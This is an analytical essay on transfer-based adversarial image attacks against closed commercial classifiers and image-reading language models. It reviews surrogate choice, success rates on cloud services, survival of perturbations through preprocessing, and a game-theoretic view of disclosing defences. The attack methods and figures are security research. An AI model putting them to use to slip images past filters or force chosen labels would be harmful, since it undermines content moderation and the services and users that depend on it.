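The success rate an attacker needs depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to get any one of a hundred banned photographs past a filter can accept a much lower rate than someone who has a single image and needs the classifier to give it a particular label.

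### Finding a surrogate

Anyone can download a trained image classifier to use as a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues add that an attacker who wants to train one needs only the training data, which typically comes from public sources. They consider transfer the most realistic threat because surrogates are easy to get, while a company can hide its own model's weights and limit queries to it.

The main objection is that a commercial model may be very different from any model the attacker can download. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) points out that many laboratory studies give the attacker the target's training data, or use a target about as complex as the surrogate. A commercial model may have an unusual architecture, far more training images and many more labels. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) similarly argues that the common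 way of evaluating transfer attacks makes an assumption that violates the black-box setting.

Mao and colleagues tested how much the surrogate matters by attacking four cloud services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They trained ResNet surrogates on only ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images per class, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on all of ImageNet. Pretraining made the surrogates clearly more accurate but hardly changed how well the attacks worked. With pretrained surrogates, the services missed the true label about 2 percentage points less often and gave the surrogate's wrong label about 2 points more often. Using a ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18 made no clear difference on average, and no architecture was best overall. An attacker evidently doesn't need a very accurate surrogate, but has no simple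 rule for choosing the best one.

However, using more surrogates can make an attack much more successful. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on commercial models that describe images in words. With three public image encoders as surrogates, the targeted attack succeeded on about 45% to 77% of images, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 23% with one encoder. The need for several surrogates is a weak obstacle, since all three encoders are free.

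### The Clarifai test

In the best-known test of the second premise, Liu and colleagues sent adversarial images to Clarifai's online classifier in 2016. They did not know the classifier's model or training data, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they built the images without querying it. They first submitted their 100 original photographs and judged all of Clarifai's labels correct.

Liu and colleagues then sent Clarifai 400 adversarial images, 200 targeted and 200 untargeted. They had built half of each kind on VGG-16 and half on an ensemble of VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai, though they give no exact rate. The table shows the results for the targeted images, with 100 in each row.

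| Surrogate | Labels irrelevant to the true content | Labels close to the target class | Average RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% | 23.6 |
| Ensemble of four | 76% | 18% | 30.7 |

For example, Clarifai labelled a picture of a pug "sea seal" and "ocean" when the target class was "sea lion". When the target class for a picture of rose hips was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, its labels included "Buddha" and "temple".

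These percentages are imprecise. With 100 images, the 18% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and Liu and colleagues decided for themselves which labels were "irrelevant" or "close". The perturbations were also much larger than the now common budget of 16/255 allows. Because the ensemble's images were changed more than those from VGG-16, the use of an ensemble may not explain all of the rise from 57% to 76%.

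Some of the irrelevant labels may have come from the size of the change alone. Random noise made GoogLeNet mislabel a third of the same photographs, and Liu and colleagues report no test of noise on Clarifai. Noise is a poor explanation for the 18%, though, because in their laboratory tests none of the five models gave a noisy image the target label.

Targeted attacks still succeeded less often on Clarifai than on a laboratory model. ResNet-152, which was not in the ensemble, gave the exact target label to 38% of the same images. Clarifai's rate was less than half that, even though labels close to the target also counted. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different labels, but it suggests that an unfamiliar model gives some protection against targeted attacks.

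### Later tests on deployed services

Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 200 photographs and 180 combinations of surrogate and attack. A service given a photograph of a baseball may return "sports" and "sphere", so they had to decide when a service was wrong. For each of their ten classes, they listed by hand the service's labels that meant the same thing, and they ignored labels below a confidence threshold.

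Averaged over the attacks built on ResNets, the true label was missing for 6% to 23% of images, depending on the service, and the surrogate's wrong label appeared for 3% to 10%. The first range includes any photographs that the service would have got wrong without an attack, so the attacks themselves achieved less. The average also includes attacks designed to minimize the perturbation, which rarely transfer and so lower the average. FGSM removed the true label about 7 percentage points more often than its iterated form, PGD, consistent with the laboratory finding that basic iterated attacks overfit the surrogate.

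Recent tests on commercial classifiers have been small. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows five targeted images, built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, that Google Cloud Vision labelled as the attacker wanted. The attack it improves on succeeded on one of the five. These are chosen examples, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) sent Baidu's classifier 60 images built on an Inception v3 and reports that its method beat its rivals by at least 5%. *DP-TRAE* (2025) fooled Baidu's service with 92% of 50 images, but it refined them with queries, so this was a hybrid attack.

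Researchers have tested image-reading models far more thoroughly. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) perturbed one photograph until five public models represented it much like a second photograph. They then asked a commercial model to describe the perturbed photograph. They counted the attack as successful if another language model rated this description similar enough to the commercial model's description of the second photograph.

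In August 2026, three such attacks were tested on five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 1,000 image pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Average success rates ranged from about two-fifths to two-thirds. Some older attacks almost never succeed against commercial models, so a service that resisted the attacks of a few years ago may not resist current ones.

The best of these attacks did use some queries, because Jia and colleagues chose several of its settings by trying them on six commercial models. Its average success rate on those six was 75%. The five models tested in August were not used to choose the settings, so the average of 67% on them is the better guide to what an attacker could do with a single attempt. These attacks also counted as successful if two descriptions were judged similar, which is a looser test than making a classifier give a particular label.

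Untargeted attacks may need only one surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used a single public model to make adversarial images, and two older commercial models captioned about two-thirds of them incorrectly. Newer models may be harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series were more robust than those in the GPT-4.1 series, although its attack changed the accompanying text as well as the image.

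These results support the second premise for image-reading models, but they provide little evidence about how often examples built on a ResNet would fool such models, because the surrogates were mostly transformers. They also suggest that publishing a model's weights is not what makes it vulnerable to transfer. Gemma 3, whose weights are public, resisted the main attack by Yuan and colleagues better than any other model tested, including the closed ones. The attack succeeded on it for 28% of images. An attacker who used Gemma's own weights would presumably do much better.

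### Acting without feedback

An attacker who needs only one success may not care which image works. If each image has a 20% chance of fooling the target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Images that resist one surrogate's perturbations often resist another's too, so repeated attempts on the same image are not independent. In the deepfake-detector study by Mamede and colleagues, 64.5% of pictures had at least one version that worked among the 60 or 80 tried. If the attempts had been independent, with the same average success rates, almost every picture would have had one.

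The attacker must also be able to keep trying after failures. If a service suspends an account after a few suspicious uploads, trying dozens of versions is impractical. The third premise is therefore plausible for an attacker who floods a filter with images, but weak for one who has a single attempt. An attacker with a single attempt can test candidates on other models first, but those models may resemble the target no better than the surrogate does.

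### Resizing and compression

Any adversarial image that fools a live service has already been through that service's own processing, so the Clarifai and cloud tests are evidence for the fourth premise. Jia and colleagues also measured the effect of particular processing steps by applying them to adversarial images before sending these to six commercial models, using 100 image pairs per model.

| Processing | Average success rate |
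|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Colour values reduced to 4 bits | 77.8% |
| Median filter over 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a network that cleans images | 58.7% |

The same attack succeeded on 75% of the full set of 1,000 pairs, so these 100 pairs were probably easier than average. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates. The median filter, which replaces each colour value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removed almost three in ten of the successes, while compression removed few.

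These images had a budget of 16/255, and smaller perturbations would probably survive less often. But the attack was not designed for any of these filters. An attacker who suspects that a service uses one can apply it, or several likely ones, to the copies whose gradients the attack averages. Query attacks that accounted for preprocessing had already overcome it easily.

### Disclosure as a game

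A company that keeps its weights secret may still help an attacker by announcing that it has defended its model, because attacks on defended models work better when they are crafted on defended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much the announcement helps.

In this game, the defender chooses an ordinary or a defended target model, and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The attacker tries to raise the target's error rate on attacked images, and the defender tries to lower it. If the defender keeps its choice secret, both sides choose at the same time; otherwise, the attacker chooses after seeing the defender's choice. The table gives the error rates on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, an iterated attack with momentum.

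| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender discloses which model it uses, it should choose the defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by keeping its choice secret. Switching to the ordinary model would lower the error rate to 34.84% if the attacker always used a defended surrogate. But if the defender always made that switch, the attacker would change to an ordinary surrogate, and the rate would rise to 58.16%.

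Neither side can therefore settle on one choice. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, both must choose at random. Let q be the probability that the defender uses the ordinary model. The attacker has no reason to prefer either surrogate when

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215, so the defender uses the ordinary model about one time in five. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate about one time in twenty. The expected error rate is 36.07%, so disclosure raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

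Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for nine attacks on two datasets. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and suggest that this conflict would also exist in more complex real settings.

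The reported figures weaken this conclusion, because the error rates include mistakes on unattacked images. The ordinary ImageNet models misclassify 24.22% of unattacked images, and the defended ones 28.34%. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM adds 10.62 points to the error of the ordinary models and 8.07 to that of the defended ones. The ordinary model is attractive in this game only because it makes fewer errors before the attack. If only the added errors counted, the defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, and disclosing it would do no harm. The same is true of five of the six attacks for which disclosure did harm on ImageNet.

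The disclosed version of the game also requires the defender to commit to a single model. A company could instead announce that it picks a model at random for each image, using an ordinary model with probability 21.5% and a defended one otherwise. The expected error rate would then be 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker used, the same as under secrecy. The company would have to hide only which model handles each image.

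The game covers only untargeted attacks and the disclosure of a single fact. Publishing the weights would help attackers far more than disclosing that fact, since white-box attacks fool even adversarially trained ResNets much more often than transfer attacks do.

### What real attackers do

Secrecy also makes it much harder for attackers to get a label of their choice. White-box targeted attacks on ordinary models nearly always succeed, but attacks on Clarifai and the cloud services usually failed to produce the intended label. The high success rates of targeted attacks on image-reading models show that this protection can weaken as attacks improve and better public surrogates appear.

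Another argument for secrecy is that few attackers would go to this trouble. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

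In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winning team was also the last to submit a solution, and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries doesn't measure the human effort an attack takes.

Real systems also often contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks made at scale, such as query-based ones. An attacker has to get past every layer and does not see the result immediately, which makes it harder to learn which attempts worked.

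Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are simple changes made without gradients, queries or knowledge of the model.

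The evidence has gaps. Much of it concerns phishing, spam and network traffic, where an attacker can rewrite the whole input and doesn't need a change too small to notice. People may not recognise a successful adversarial image as an attack, since it looks like an ordinary photograph that the classifier got wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

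The prevalence of simple attacks does not show that secrecy works. Hiding a model's weights may be one reason attackers seldom use gradients, but it does not stop those who would have relied on guesswork anyway. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.
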